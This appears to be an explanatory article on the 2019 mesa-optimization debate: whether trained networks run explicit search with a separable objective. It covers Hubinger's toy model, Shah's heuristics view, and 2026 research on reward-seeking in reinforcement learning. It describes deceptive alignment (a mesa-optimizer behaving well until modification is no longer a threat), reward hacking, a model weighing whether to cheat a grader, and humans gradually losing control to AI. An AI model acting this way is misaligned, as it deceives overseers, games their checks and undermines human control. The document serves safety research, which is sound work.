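# Early doubts that trained neural networks run an explicit search with a separable objective

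## What the 2019 paper on learned optimization claimed

In AI safety research, mesa-optimization means that training produces a neural network that itself runs an optimization process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They warned that such a network might pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, and that developers might not be able to detect the difference from its training scores. Over the next year and a half, Rohin Shah, Matthew Barnett and other researchers accepted much of the warning but doubted that networks would work the way the paper described. They expected a capable network to contain a great many learned rules of thumb rather than a search guided by one objective that somebody could find and read.

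### Networks, policies and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the position on a game board, and computes an output, such as a label or a move. A system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. A game-playing network's policy determines its move in every position, including positions that never came up in training.

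Developers use *gradient descent* to set a network's parameters rather than writing them by hand. They choose a score (a loss to lower or a reward to raise) and start from random parameters. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase would make the score on some training examples better or worse. It then moves every parameter a little in the better direction and repeats the process, often millions of times. *Mesa-Optimization*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that finding which direction to change the numbers is much easier than finding the right numbers from scratch.

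Gradient descent improves a network's behavior on the training examples. It doesn't specify which algorithm inside the network produces that behavior, and the dispute is about that algorithm.

### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

Shah explained the paper's idea with tic-tac-toe in the June 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research. In the example, a process tries out programs and keeps the ones that play well. Early on, it might find a program made of *heuristics*, rules that map a kind of situation to a good response without comparing alternatives, such as taking the center square or placing the third mark when you have two in a row, and later it might find minimax.

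A minimax program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, until every line of play has ended. It scores the final boards, for example +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions one move later if it is the program's turn, or the lowest if it is the opponent's turn, because a good opponent will choose that one. The program plays the move with the best resulting score. The board can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so a computer can go through all of them.

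Minimax is a kind of *tree search*. Each possible move is a branch, each reply is a further branch, and the program compares the positions the branches lead to before it picks a move. The tree for chess or Go is far too big to search completely, so programs follow promising branches part of the way and estimate how good the positions there are.

A careful list of heuristics can play tic-tac-toe as well as minimax does, but it is harder to adapt if the task changes. Suppose three in a row now loses. A programmer can adapt minimax by swapping the +1 and the −1 and leaving everything else alone. In the list, the rule "complete a row" now loses the game, and the programmer has to recheck every other rule. Minimax is easier to change because it has a *separable objective*, one stored apart from the machinery that pursues it. The list has no such part, and its rules favor winning only because something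 selected rules that win.

Hubinger and colleagues also used tic-tac-toe, but to make a different point. They wrote that simple rules give perfect play, so a training process doesn't need to find a program that searches. The two uses of the example are compatible, and together they contain much of the later argument. A selection process could happen to produce a program that searches, but skill at a task doesn't prove that the program searches.

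### What counts as an optimizer

The paper defines a system as an *optimizer* if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system".

The paper requires a space of options, which can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar", so an option can be as small as one move or as large as a whole way of behaving.

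The system must search through that space internally. A table that stores a good move for every position fails this condition, however well it plays, because it retrieves the stored move without evaluating any alternatives.

The system also has to contain an explicit representation of the objective that scores the options, as minimax contains the line that assigns +1, 0 or −1. This condition is the least clear, because Hubinger and colleagues gave no test for when something inside a neural network counts as explicit, and people soon read the word in different ways. In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a forum post that Barnett published later in 2019, one participant took "explicit" to mean that you could easily extract the content, and predicted that nobody would easily extract a coherent reward function from a human brain.

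The definition is about internal structure, so behavior alone cannot settle whether a system meets it. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs. Image classifiers are generally like the bottle cap, because training optimizes them for accuracy but they do not optimize anything themselves. Gradient descent meets the definition, since it searches through parameter settings for ones that score well.

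In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the paper defines optimizers by their internals. Researchers want to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That depends partly on how simple an optimizer is, by whatever measure of simplicity gradient descent favors, and it is hard to assess its simplicity without saying what it looks like inside.

### Two optimizers, two objectives

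If training produces a network that meets the definition, there are two optimizers. The *base optimizer* is the training process, normally gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the loss or reward that it improves. The network is the *mesa-optimizer* (the paper takes "mesa" from Greek, as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion that its own search uses is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training produced that worked well enough.

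Hubinger and colleagues used "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that itself runs an optimization algorithm, not a separate agent inside the network. They were concerned with *learned search*, which gradient descent would build into the network without anyone intending it. In 2019, the best programs for Go, chess and shogi combined learned heuristics with a tree search, but engineers had written that search by hand.

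The paper puts the relation between the two objectives in a pair of equations, on the idealized assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. On the left, training selects the parameters whose policy does best by the base objective. On the right, the network selects the policy that does best by the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the left side only through the policy, so two networks that behave the same way in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ. Training therefore has no direct way to select the network with the right mesa-objective.

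In a toy example, developers train an agent to reach the door in a set of mazes where all the doors happen to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent might still head for the doors. It might instead blunder into walls, which is a fairly harmless failure, or navigate skillfully to a red object, remaining fully capable but pursuing the wrong goal. *Inner alignment* is the problem of preventing this last outcome by making the mesa-objective match the base objective. *Outer alignment* is the older problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want.

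"Risks from Learned Optimization" used human evolution as an analogy but warned that it would not stand up to close scrutiny. Natural selection favors organisms that spread their genes, yet people plan for other things and sometimes decide not to have children. The paper's greatest concern was a mesa-optimizer that understands its training well enough to behave as its trainers wish until the threat of modification has passed, and then pursues its own objective.

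### Why it mattered where the objective sits

Developers could not tell which objective the agent in the red-door mazes had learned just by watching it in training, so they would have to look inside it. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, described in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) two ways to find a system's objective. Researchers can treat the system as a black box and infer its objective from the outcomes its decisions lead to, or they can try to understand the algorithm it runs. Mikulik was more enthusiastic about the second approach, but acknowledged that people who study the insides of networks had given little attention to objectives.

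A separable objective would make transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a network's internal computations mean, far more promising. The tools might locate an objective stored in one place, and developers could then compare it with the one they intended before releasing the system. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for tools that would show whether a system is optimizing and for what, and they raised the idea of training that selects networks partly on their internal workings. A commenter under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* wrote that if the worrying models really do search, that "could enable us to factor models into pieces".

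Even then, the objective might not be easy to read. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds a function that favors long paths, and another called "my_maximizer" holds a function that in fact minimizes. The program therefore finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its real objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that a tool that showed you the names but not the workings would mislead you. A trained network doesn't even have such labels. And although the maze program stores its objective separately, you can't tell what that objective is for until you also understand the search that uses it.

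All of this assumes that the network has an objective. If its competence comes from thousands of heuristics instead, a tool built to extract its objective may return nothing or a simple but false answer. The disagreement over internal structure was therefore also a disagreement over which safety research to do.

### How much the authors claimed

"Risks from Learned Optimization" claimed less than many readers remember. It gave reasons to expect learned search in future systems, chiefly that search copes well with varied tasks and that a short search procedure can replace a long and complicated policy. Its view of the systems that existed in 2019 was close to what its critics would say. Developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, so for many models it seemed best for training to do most of the optimizing and leave behind "simply a network of highly-tuned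 heuristics". The closest example of a mesa-optimizer in the paper was work on networks that learn to adapt to new tasks without retraining.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* concedes that "there is no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'". Without one, and with so little visible inside a network, it was hard to judge whether any given model qualified. According to a footnote, the real worry is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective", and the paper only assumes that search is enough to produce coherent objectives. The footnote calls it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. That uncertainty is important because a critic could deny that search is necessary and still accept that networks could pursue unsafe objectives. The conclusion describes the whole work as "still only speculative".

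Hubinger made no stronger claims on AXRP in 2021. Hubinger had no idea how often the networks of the day were mesa-optimizers, but guessed that most were not. Hubinger thought OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was probably "a grab bag of heuristics" that training had selected because they won games. It looked as though it was trying to win, but Hubinger argued that this did not establish how it worked inside. The two sides therefore had little disagreement about existing networks, but they differed about what more capable ones would look like.

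### Three views of a capable network

Not all of the paper's authors held to the strict definition. Mikulik wrote in *Utility ≠ Reward* that the "optimiser" in "mesa-optimiser" was best taken as a metaphor for goal-directedness, and said in the discussion of Barnett's post that "optimisation is too much theory" but that talk of goals was not. Shah's view was at first close to the paper's. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that mesa-optimizers were quite likely if people ever built artificial general intelligence, because gradient descent seemed too weak an optimizer to get there without producing a stronger one. By the end of the year, he had come to doubt this.

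Three views came out of these exchanges. On the *learned search* view, sufficiently capable networks will contain an explicit search and an objective that guides it, more or less as the paper defined them. On the *bundle of heuristics* view, such networks will consist mostly of rules that fire in the right situations, with no distinct objective. On the *loose goal-directedness* view, a system is goal-directed, whatever its mechanism, if supposing that it pursues a goal predicts its behavior well, and it is dangerous if the goal is a bad one. The last two views are compatible, and the doubters tended to hold both.

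These views differ on several questions. Does skill across unfamiliar tasks require search, or can a large enough set of heuristics produce it? Can a network that never searches still fail competently, as in the red-object example? Is a search plus an objective the shortest way to write down a good policy, and does gradient descent favor short descriptions at all? The remaining questions were what researchers would find inside a capable network and whether they could extract an objective from it, which nobody in 2019 had the tools to answer.

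## The case that training will produce networks that search

The main argument for learned search starts from the variety of situations that a network has to handle. Training must prepare a heuristic in advance for every kind of situation that will come up, but a network that searches can leave much of that work until it sees the situation and then work out the best action for that case. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 paper about when learned search should appear, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued that training will increasingly favor search as tasks become more varied. They gave a small mathematical model of this argument, which doesn't depend on their other argument about how short a search procedure can be.

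### Tuning in advance and choosing on the spot

Most of the policies a network could have are useless, and finding a good one means ruling out the rest. Hubinger and colleagues measured this work in bits, one for each halving of the set of candidates, so narrowing 1,024 policies to one takes ten bits. They hypothesized that any level of performance in an environment requires some minimum number of bits, regardless of their source.

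A commenter found this measure confusing for gradient descent, which adjusts a single network step by step without listing the candidates it rejects. Someone suggested asking what share of possible parameter settings would score at least as well as the trained network. If one in a million would, training has supplied about 20 bits. This gives the measure a meaning, though still a loose one, because there are infinitely many settings.

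The bits can come from two places. Training can supply them by selecting a finely tuned policy, or the network can supply them while it runs by selecting among actions. Hubinger and colleagues thought that chess, Go and shogi already showed the limits of relying on training alone. These games branch so much that a player constantly faces positions that nobody has seen before, and the best programs of 2019 dealt with this by running a hand-written tree search at every move. The authors then imagined a DQN agent, a network that learns to rate each available move directly, with no search built in. If developers could train one to play chess well, they wrote, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. (They added a condition about reasonable computing limits after a commenter pointed out that, with enough memory, the agent could simply store a good move for every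 position.)

Engineers added search to their chess programs because it helped, but that doesn't show that a network without search must play badly. The critics' claims about chess and Dota directly address this gap in the argument.

The other example compares plants with animals. Evolution tunes a plant's responses directly and has to spread that tuning over a huge range of circumstances, so each response stays simple. An animal with a nervous system can select some of its responses itself, based on what it perceives at that moment. Humans do this so much that they find good policies in places where none of their ancestors lived. The comparison is good evidence that deciding on the spot is useful, but weaker evidence that animals decide by searching, because a nervous system can also hold far more heuristics than a plant can.

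Novelty matters to the argument because training can only correct a policy after the network has acted. In a February 2021 interview on AXRP, Hubinger said that we should expect models to learn search because it "generalizes really well" and is a relatively simple procedure. Filan asked why developers couldn't train the system on the situations where they would use it. Hubinger answered that the world keeps changing, if only because the date advances, and that continual training doesn't remove the difficulty because each new data point is a small deployment. The network has to respond before anyone can use the result to correct it.

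### A toy model of the trade

Hubinger and colleagues expressed the argument as a formula. Suppose training supplies $P$ bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The environment contains $N$ types of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The trained network itself supplies $x$ bits each time it runs, and building a network that can do this uses $f(x)$ of the training bits.

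That leaves $P - f(x)$ bits for tuning heuristics. A heuristic tuned for one type of task does nothing for the others, so these bits have to be divided among $N$ types. The network's own search doesn't have to be divided, because the network faces one task at a time and can put all $x$ bits into it. The total that each task receives is

$$T(x) = \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The model assumes that training finds the value of $x$ that maximizes this total. One more bit of search adds 1 to the total and subtracts $f'(x)/N$, where $f'(x)$ is the number of training bits that the extra bit requires. Adding search therefore increases the total until $f'(x) = N$ or the training bits run out. With more types of task, moving a training bit out of heuristics reduces performance on any one task by less, so the optimal amount of search is higher.

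The paper has no worked numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the effect. Let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that each further bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. Then $f'(x) = 2x$, and the best choice is $x = N/2$ as long as $f(x) \le P$.

| Types of task ($N$) | Bits per task from heuristics alone | Best amount of search ($x$) | Training bits spent on search | Bits per task with search |
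|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 25 | 102.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 400 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 31.6 |

With 10 types of task, the network is almost entirely heuristics, and search raises the total only from 100 bits to 102.5. With 40 types, search supplies more than half of the total. With 100 types, $x = N/2$ would mean 50 bits of search, which would require 2,500 bits, more than the 1,000 available. Training therefore uses all 1,000 bits for search and gets $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6, where heuristics alone would give 10.

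In this example the heuristics disappear once there are 64 types of task. Beyond that, a network without search would keep getting worse as $N$ grew, while a network with search would stay at 31.6 bits per task. In the paper, search comes to dominate in the sense that, as $N$ increases without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and only $x$ remains.

The model can't be used to place a real system in the table, because nobody knows $f$ for a neural network and $N$ depends on how finely you divide up the environment. A footnote in the paper describes its definition of $N$ as somewhat vague. The paper fairly calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and the model's conclusions depend almost entirely on two of them.

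### Does one search fit every task?

In the formula, $f$ depends on $x$ but not on $N$, so learning to search is equally hard whether the network will face ten types of task or a thousand. The footnote's justification was that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment.

A commenter called this "blatantly false" unless only things like AIXI count as optimizers. AIXI is an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis and would need unlimited computing power. Humans would not qualify under that definition. Any search that has to finish in a reasonable time needs knowledge of its subject, such as which options it can ignore. Any such knowledge that training has already produced has to be built into the search, or the network will waste effort rediscovering it. One of the commenter's examples from computer science was finding the longest route through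 a network of points, which is extremely hard in general but easy if all the connections are one-way and never form a loop. A searcher that knows this can use a fast method that would fail elsewhere.

The objection makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose the cost of learning to search grows in proportion to the number of task types, so that $f(x) = x^2N/10$. The total becomes

$$T(x) = \frac{1000}{N} - \frac{x^2}{10} + x$$

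and the best value of $x$ is 5 whether $N$ is 10 or 100. With 10 types of task, search raises the total from 100 to 102.5, exactly as before. With 100 types it raises the total from 10 to 12.5, not to 31.6. The gain is 2.5 bits in both cases. It is still a bigger share of a smaller total, so variety hasn't become irrelevant, but the network no longer turns into a pure searcher. Above 400 types even the 2.5 bits begin to shrink, because the training budget can't pay for five bits of search any more.

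One of the paper's authors replied that $f(x)$ obviously varies with the environment and that the footnote should say so, but that the model only needs it to be *relatively* independent of the environment. The author suspected that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require, and less in how hard it is to learn to optimize in them. The result still holds if the dependence is small. If 100 types of task raise $f(x)$ by 10%, to $1.1x^2$, the best total falls only from 31.6 to about 30.2. A participant answered with the opposite intuition, held "quite strongly", and the exchange went no further. The argument therefore depends on a quantity that the two sides guessed at differently and could not measure.

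The other important assumption is that every type of task needs a completely distinct policy. A commenter doubted this because GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did well on many language tasks with the single policy of predicting the next word. When tasks have a lot in common, preparing in advance becomes more worthwhile as their number grows, because the same preparation serves all of them. In the toy model, 100 tasks that fall into 10 families with shared heuristics behave like $N = 10$, and search again plays only a minor role.

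### What a search needs to know

Another commenter disputed the claim that search generalizes well, arguing that it does so only if the system can accurately determine its options, the consequences of each, and how good those consequences are. The commenter thought it extremely unclear that a trained network could do all three well enough.

A chess program doesn't have this problem. The rules specify which moves are legal, what the board will look like after each one, and who has won at the end. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, had a perfect simulator of each game, and the commenter argued that this was why its search worked correctly in positions it had never seen. A household robot clearing the table in an unfamiliar house has to work out what it can pick up, whether the glass will survive being stacked, and whether a half-full cup counts as clutter. If it is wrong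 about any of these, a thorough search will only find the plan that is best under its mistaken assumptions.

Small errors also add up over a long plan. If a network predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a 20-step plan will go as predicted only about 36% of the time. More searching can do harm, because a search that compares thousands of plans tends to pick one it has overrated. A network that searches can limit the damage by planning a few steps at a time and checking the actual state before planning more. The objection shows that the argument's examples, chess and Go, are unusually favorable to search. It doesn't show that heuristics would do better in unfamiliar houses, since they fail there too.

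This objection has the same root as the one about the cost function. A searcher has to learn about options, consequences and values for each new type of task, and this makes $f$ grow with $N$. Some of that knowledge transfers between tasks. For example, a network that has learned that glasses break can use this in every kitchen. But many heuristics transfer too. Variety favors search to the extent that a searcher's knowledge transfers better than heuristics do, and the toy model simply assumes complete transfer for search and none for heuristics.

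### Whether training would get there

Even if search would give the best performance, training might not find it. In the toy model, training picks the best value of $x$ outright, whereas gradient descent improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this as *reachability*, the requirement that there be a path to the searching network along which performance improves more or less continuously. They acknowledged that this could be a serious obstacle, since much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. For example, the part of a minimax program that lists moves doesn't improve play without the part that scores them.

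They expected the design of the network to matter too. A network that can save intermediate results and return to them has much more time to complete a search, so memory should make learned search more likely. A penalty on running time should make it less likely, because it favors useful heuristics computed in advance, during training. Building a search in by hand could also reduce the need for the network to learn one. In 2019 the natural example of a network with memory was a recurrent network, which passes information from one time step to the next. The language models of 2026, which write out their reasoning before they answer, have a much larger working memory.

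The paper suggested another way that training could produce search. People often pursue goals by weighing options, so a network that has to predict people may need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could then use for its own decisions. A commenter tested this argument by replacing "optimization" with other words. Being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize, and even for arithmetic, the machinery for reasoning about it may differ from that for doing a sum. The idea is more convincing for tasks such as writing fiction or judging court cases, where the easiest way to reproduce human judgments might be to reason as a human does. The participant who gave those examples still called it "a pretty speculative argument, even for this sequence".

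If variety does push training toward search, developers could counter this by keeping each system's tasks narrow. Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility of building many specialized services that together do what one general system would. But narrow training conflicts with a standard way of making systems reliable. On AXRP, Hubinger described how developers try to anticipate changes in the world and train on those as well. In the toy model, this broader training raises $N$ and favors learned search.

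### Varied training in 2026

Seven years later, researchers returned to a similar question about language models. Developers train these models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader or another model rewards good results. Each kind of task, together with its grader, is an environment. A model can earn reward by learning how to do each task, or by learning to work out what the grader will reward and acting on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls the second approach *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model is seeking reward without hacking it if, for example, it considers cheating on a programming test but decides not to because a grader would probably catch the cheating.

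*Physics of RL*, a forum post, gives a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use task-specific skills. Each approach improves faster the more often the language model uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can dominate if it gets more reward at first and the local skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. Adding environments further favors reward-seeking, provided it gets more reward on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

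This is close to the 2019 argument, but it adds the missing variable, the amount of transfer, as something to measure rather than assume. The post lists its own strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task directly never improves the reward-seeking approach to it, which is hard to believe of a real model. One commenter thought that context-specific motives might quite plausibly make the best strategies easier to learn, which would reverse the result.

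On December 3, 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. The researchers checked the framework against actual training pipelines. They argued that quantitative measurements would give people common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject. The hypothesis in *Physics of RL*, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, is an obvious candidate for such a test.

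If experiments bear that hypothesis out, they will support the first half of the 2019 argument, that varied tasks lead to general strategies. So far the hypothesis rests on a toy model, and *Physics of RL* advises against developing that model much further until experiments have confirmed some of its features. The new work gives much less support to the second half, that general strategies lead to search. A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic probably generalizes well across environments too, and it isn't reward-seeking. A network can also do arithmetic without comparing alternatives. Reward-seeking is closer to search than arithmetic is. The model in Meinke's programming example considers an option, predicts what will follow and judges the result by the reward, the same three things that the commenter in 2019 said a search must get right. But the definition of reward-seeking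 concerns what a model reasons about. It doesn't require the model to generate and score a range of options, or the network to store an objective separately from everything else. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also explains how a habit that the language model already shows occasionally spreads, whereas Hubinger and colleagues needed gradient descent to build a search where there had been none.

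Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking have so far given mixed results. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) described an attempt to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it hardly refutes the original. Both experiments compared models with more and less training, but neither varied how many kinds of task the training contained, which is what the argument from variety is about.

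## Rohin Shah's case that heuristics are enough

Varied tasks favor learned search only if a network gains more from searching than from learning more heuristics. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that it would. He had given Hubinger and colleagues feedback on earlier versions of their paper. In June 2019, in the comments under their discussion of when learned search should appear, Shah argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. The exchange then turned to whether a capable system would have a distinct objective at all, which mattered more for safety.

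### Chess with the search switched off

Hubinger and colleagues had cited chess, Go and shogi as games where heuristics tuned in advance stop being enough. Shah responded with the example of AlphaZero, which combines a hand-written tree search with a neural network that suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. He was fairly sure that AlphaZero would still be very good if the network picked each move during games without the search. He also bet that a larger network with more computing power would keep getting better without the search.

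A coauthor of the paper replied that the network alone played at about the level of an International Master, the rank below grandmaster, which is very good but not superhuman. *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* (Byrnes, 2019) asked the same question on June 30, and someone answered that the network was at professional level but not superhuman. Both answers support Shah's first claim. But AlphaZero's developers also used the tree search in training, so the network learned from games that the search had played. AlphaZero therefore did not become skilled without search, though this doesn't show that the finished network itself searches.

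Nobody in the thread knew what the network did internally. The paper's author suspected that it already did some searching and would have to do more to match the full program. Shah suspected instead that if the current network was doing something like a tree search, a larger version trained the same way would not.

The paper's toy model gives Shah's prediction some support. In the earlier example with 40 types of task and 1,000 bits of training, search supplied 20 of the 35 bits that each task received. With 10,000 bits of training, the best split still gives each task 20 bits from search, but heuristics supply 240. The share from search falls from 57% to 8%. The model therefore supports only a weaker version of the prediction, in which search remains but matters much less.

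Shah's other examples were the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft, where a system has no perfect simulator like AlphaZero's and has to learn how the game responds. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, did not use AlphaZero's approach, and most of the optimization seemed to have happened during training. Shah acknowledged that the two systems might have learned to search internally without anyone being able to tell. The examples therefore show only that developers can train a strong player without building a search into it.

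Shah's broadest claim about chess was that a very large bundle of learned heuristics could play it well, given enough capacity and training ("say, all of the computing resources in the world today"). He accepted that adding a small hand-written search could improve any such player, and he expected the best player at any given level of computing power to combine heuristics with search.

With no limit on size, the claim that heuristics alone could reach any level of skill is trivially true, because a program could store a table of moves. But chess has about $10^{44}$ legal positions, far too many for any real computer to store, so the important question is how much skill heuristics provide at practical sizes. The paper's author called this a question of degree, saying that in a varied environment heuristics do pretty well, some search does better, and more search does better still. Shah agreed,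 but said that this didn't contradict the claim.

### A game that heuristics cannot play

Another participant replied with a counterexample, a game in which two players start with an empty string. On each turn, the player adds "A" or "B" to the end, and the game replaces the whole string with its SHA-256 hash. After ten turns, player 1 wins if the first bit of the string is 1, and player 2 wins if it is 0.

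SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits. The same text always produces the same bits. But if you change one letter, about half the bits change, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without running the function.

In chess, a player who is a queen ahead usually wins, and a network can learn this from examples. But in the hashing game, the string after six turns looks like random bits whether it leads to a win or a loss, and experience with one string doesn't help with the next. To find out where a sequence of letters leads, you have to compute the hashes one after another.

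With two choices on each of ten turns, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ lines of play. Minimax may have to check all of them to find the best first move. It can sometimes stop early, because once it finds a winning move for a player, it doesn't have to check that player's alternative. But even in the best case, it has to check 32 lines to prove that player 1 can win, because it has to cover both choices on each of the opponent's five turns.

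A heuristic could exploit the fact that player 2 moves last. If the final bits behave like coin flips, player 2 can force a win from about 98% of random starting strings. That makes player 2 the likely winner, but it doesn't determine which letters player 2 should play.

As first stated, the game always begins with the empty string, so players choose a letter in only 1,023 positions, and a network could memorize a good choice for each one. The participant also suggested a one-player version that starts from a random string, which largely prevents this. A player who picks letters blindly wins that version half the time, while one who can compute the hashes can test sequences until one works, which takes two attempts on average.

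Shah agreed that the counterexample worked, but said that the claim was meant for "realistic" tasks, "which I don't yet know how to define". Without a definition, he could set aside any task that turned out to need search, which made the claim much harder to test. The restriction does have a basis, though. Heuristics depend on similar situations calling for similar responses, as they do in most practical work, whereas cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that similar inputs would have unrelated outputs.

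Later in the thread, Shah became less sure about the concession and wondered whether a network might get some accuracy in the one-player game without memorizing it. That seems unlikely, because a network would have to learn to compute the hash exactly to beat a coin flip, and a nearly correct hash is no more useful than a random one. Gradient descent would have no series of small improvements to follow. The game therefore proves that some tasks require search, but ordinary training on it probably wouldn't produce a network that searches.

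### Does learning count as search?

A participant then suggested machine learning itself as a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. This was a more serious challenge than the hashing game, because a general AI system would presumably have to keep learning new things after training.

Shah answered that people learn reasonably well without "search", depending on how loosely you use the word, and so do networks trained to pick up new tasks quickly. Even standard learning algorithms such as gradient descent didn't look like search to him.

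This use of the word is narrower than the paper's, which explains some of the disagreement. Shah accepted that standard learning algorithms aren't bags of heuristics either and have a clearly defined objective. A network that ran such an algorithm internally would therefore fit the paper's warning well enough, whether or not you called it a searcher.

The participant who had suggested machine learning replied that the idea came partly from watching a child play logic puzzles. In a new game, the child tries moves at random and goes back when they fail. With practice she begins to recognize solutions earlier, sometimes at once. Then the puzzles get harder, her intuitions stop working, and she returns to trial and error. "This sure seems like 'search' to me," the participant wrote.

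Shah agreed that you are searching if you know the rules and can work out what each move would do. Usually you don't have such a good model, he wrote, "and then you need something else". He also accepted that reinforcement learning looks like search when rewards are rare, but doubted that this would get very far. With demonstrations or frequent rewards, learning looked to him more like following instructions.

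The puzzle example is better evidence for learned search than chess is. The child searches when her heuristics run out, and unfamiliar situations are where safety researchers most want to predict what a system will do. The example also fits Shah's view to some extent, because she eventually relies on intuition and stops searching. A capable system could likewise use heuristics most of the time and search when they fail. Neither side's term, "search" or "heuristics", describes such a system well.

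### A system without "two clean parts"

The participant who had suggested machine learning also asked why this mattered. Shah replied that he thought it plausible that training would produce systems with broad capabilities, which could handle fairly new areas where they had little experience. In that respect they would be like the paper's mesa-optimizers. But they would not consist of "two clean parts (mesa objective + capabilities)", so in unfamiliar situations they might not be pursuing any single obvious objective.

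If the agent in the red-door mazes has learned to look for red things, it has a definite objective, although the wrong one, and anyone who knew this could predict where it would go in a new maze. An imaginary office assistant, by contrast, has learned to keep costs down and to do what senior staff ask, two habits that rarely conflict in training. If a senior manager then asks for something very expensive, the assistant's response depends on which habit the details of the request trigger more strongly, and a different wording might reverse it. There may be no stored objective that a researcher could read to predict the response.

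Shah's real example was humans. He wrote that they don't seem to optimize for one objective, and that even people who think about this a lot are often unsure what their goal is. They also seem to change their objective. For example, someone who wants a family might then realize that a life of public service would be more fulfilling.

Someone asked whether a mixed system would be more efficient than one with two cleanly separated parts. If it weren't, developers could use transparency tools and verification to force a network into the cleaner form. Shah wasn't sure but suspected that the mixed system was more efficient, again mainly because humans and animals seem to be built that way. He thought it quite plausible that developers would use a more interpretable process than evolution, and that this would push networks toward a clean separation. He didn't know whether this separation would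 be safer.

Relying on humans weakens this argument. They are relevant as the only known example of general intelligence, but they are a single example, and gradient descent differs from evolution in many ways. Shah expects that developers might do better than evolution, and if they do, there is much less reason to expect a mixed-up system.

He made the same case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 6, 2019 with a group that studies the future of AI. He thought that networks trained by reinforcement learning learn heuristics through gradient descent that tend to go along with high reward, and that they follow these heuristics without working out what would get the most reward. Classic arguments about AI risk, he said, instead describe an intelligence that can take in any objective and pursue it, so that giving it the wrong one leads to catastrophe. He expected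 artificial general intelligence to rely on heuristics too, if developers built it within a decade or two using something like the methods of the time. It would contain "a mishmash of all of these heuristics" that pointed in a particular direction.

### Why this was not an argument for safety

A participant in the thread pointed out that a system could be very dangerous if it changes its objective. It might follow human norms for years and then decide to become strategic, like a person who has a sudden insight or reads something on the internet. Shah replied that he was only trying to forecast what such systems would look like. He wrote that they might well be even more dangerous than those in the paper, but might also be safer, because people might be able to convince them to adopt goals closer to our own.

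His interviewers at AI Impacts pressed him on the same point, and one noted that a very powerful human could do harm without maximizing anything. Shah agreed that his view was "not an argument for complete safety". He accepted the paper's reasons for worrying about mesa-optimization, including the possibility that a system's capabilities would carry over to new situations while its objective did not. He also thought AI systems could still slowly replace people in running the economy until humans lost control of the future.

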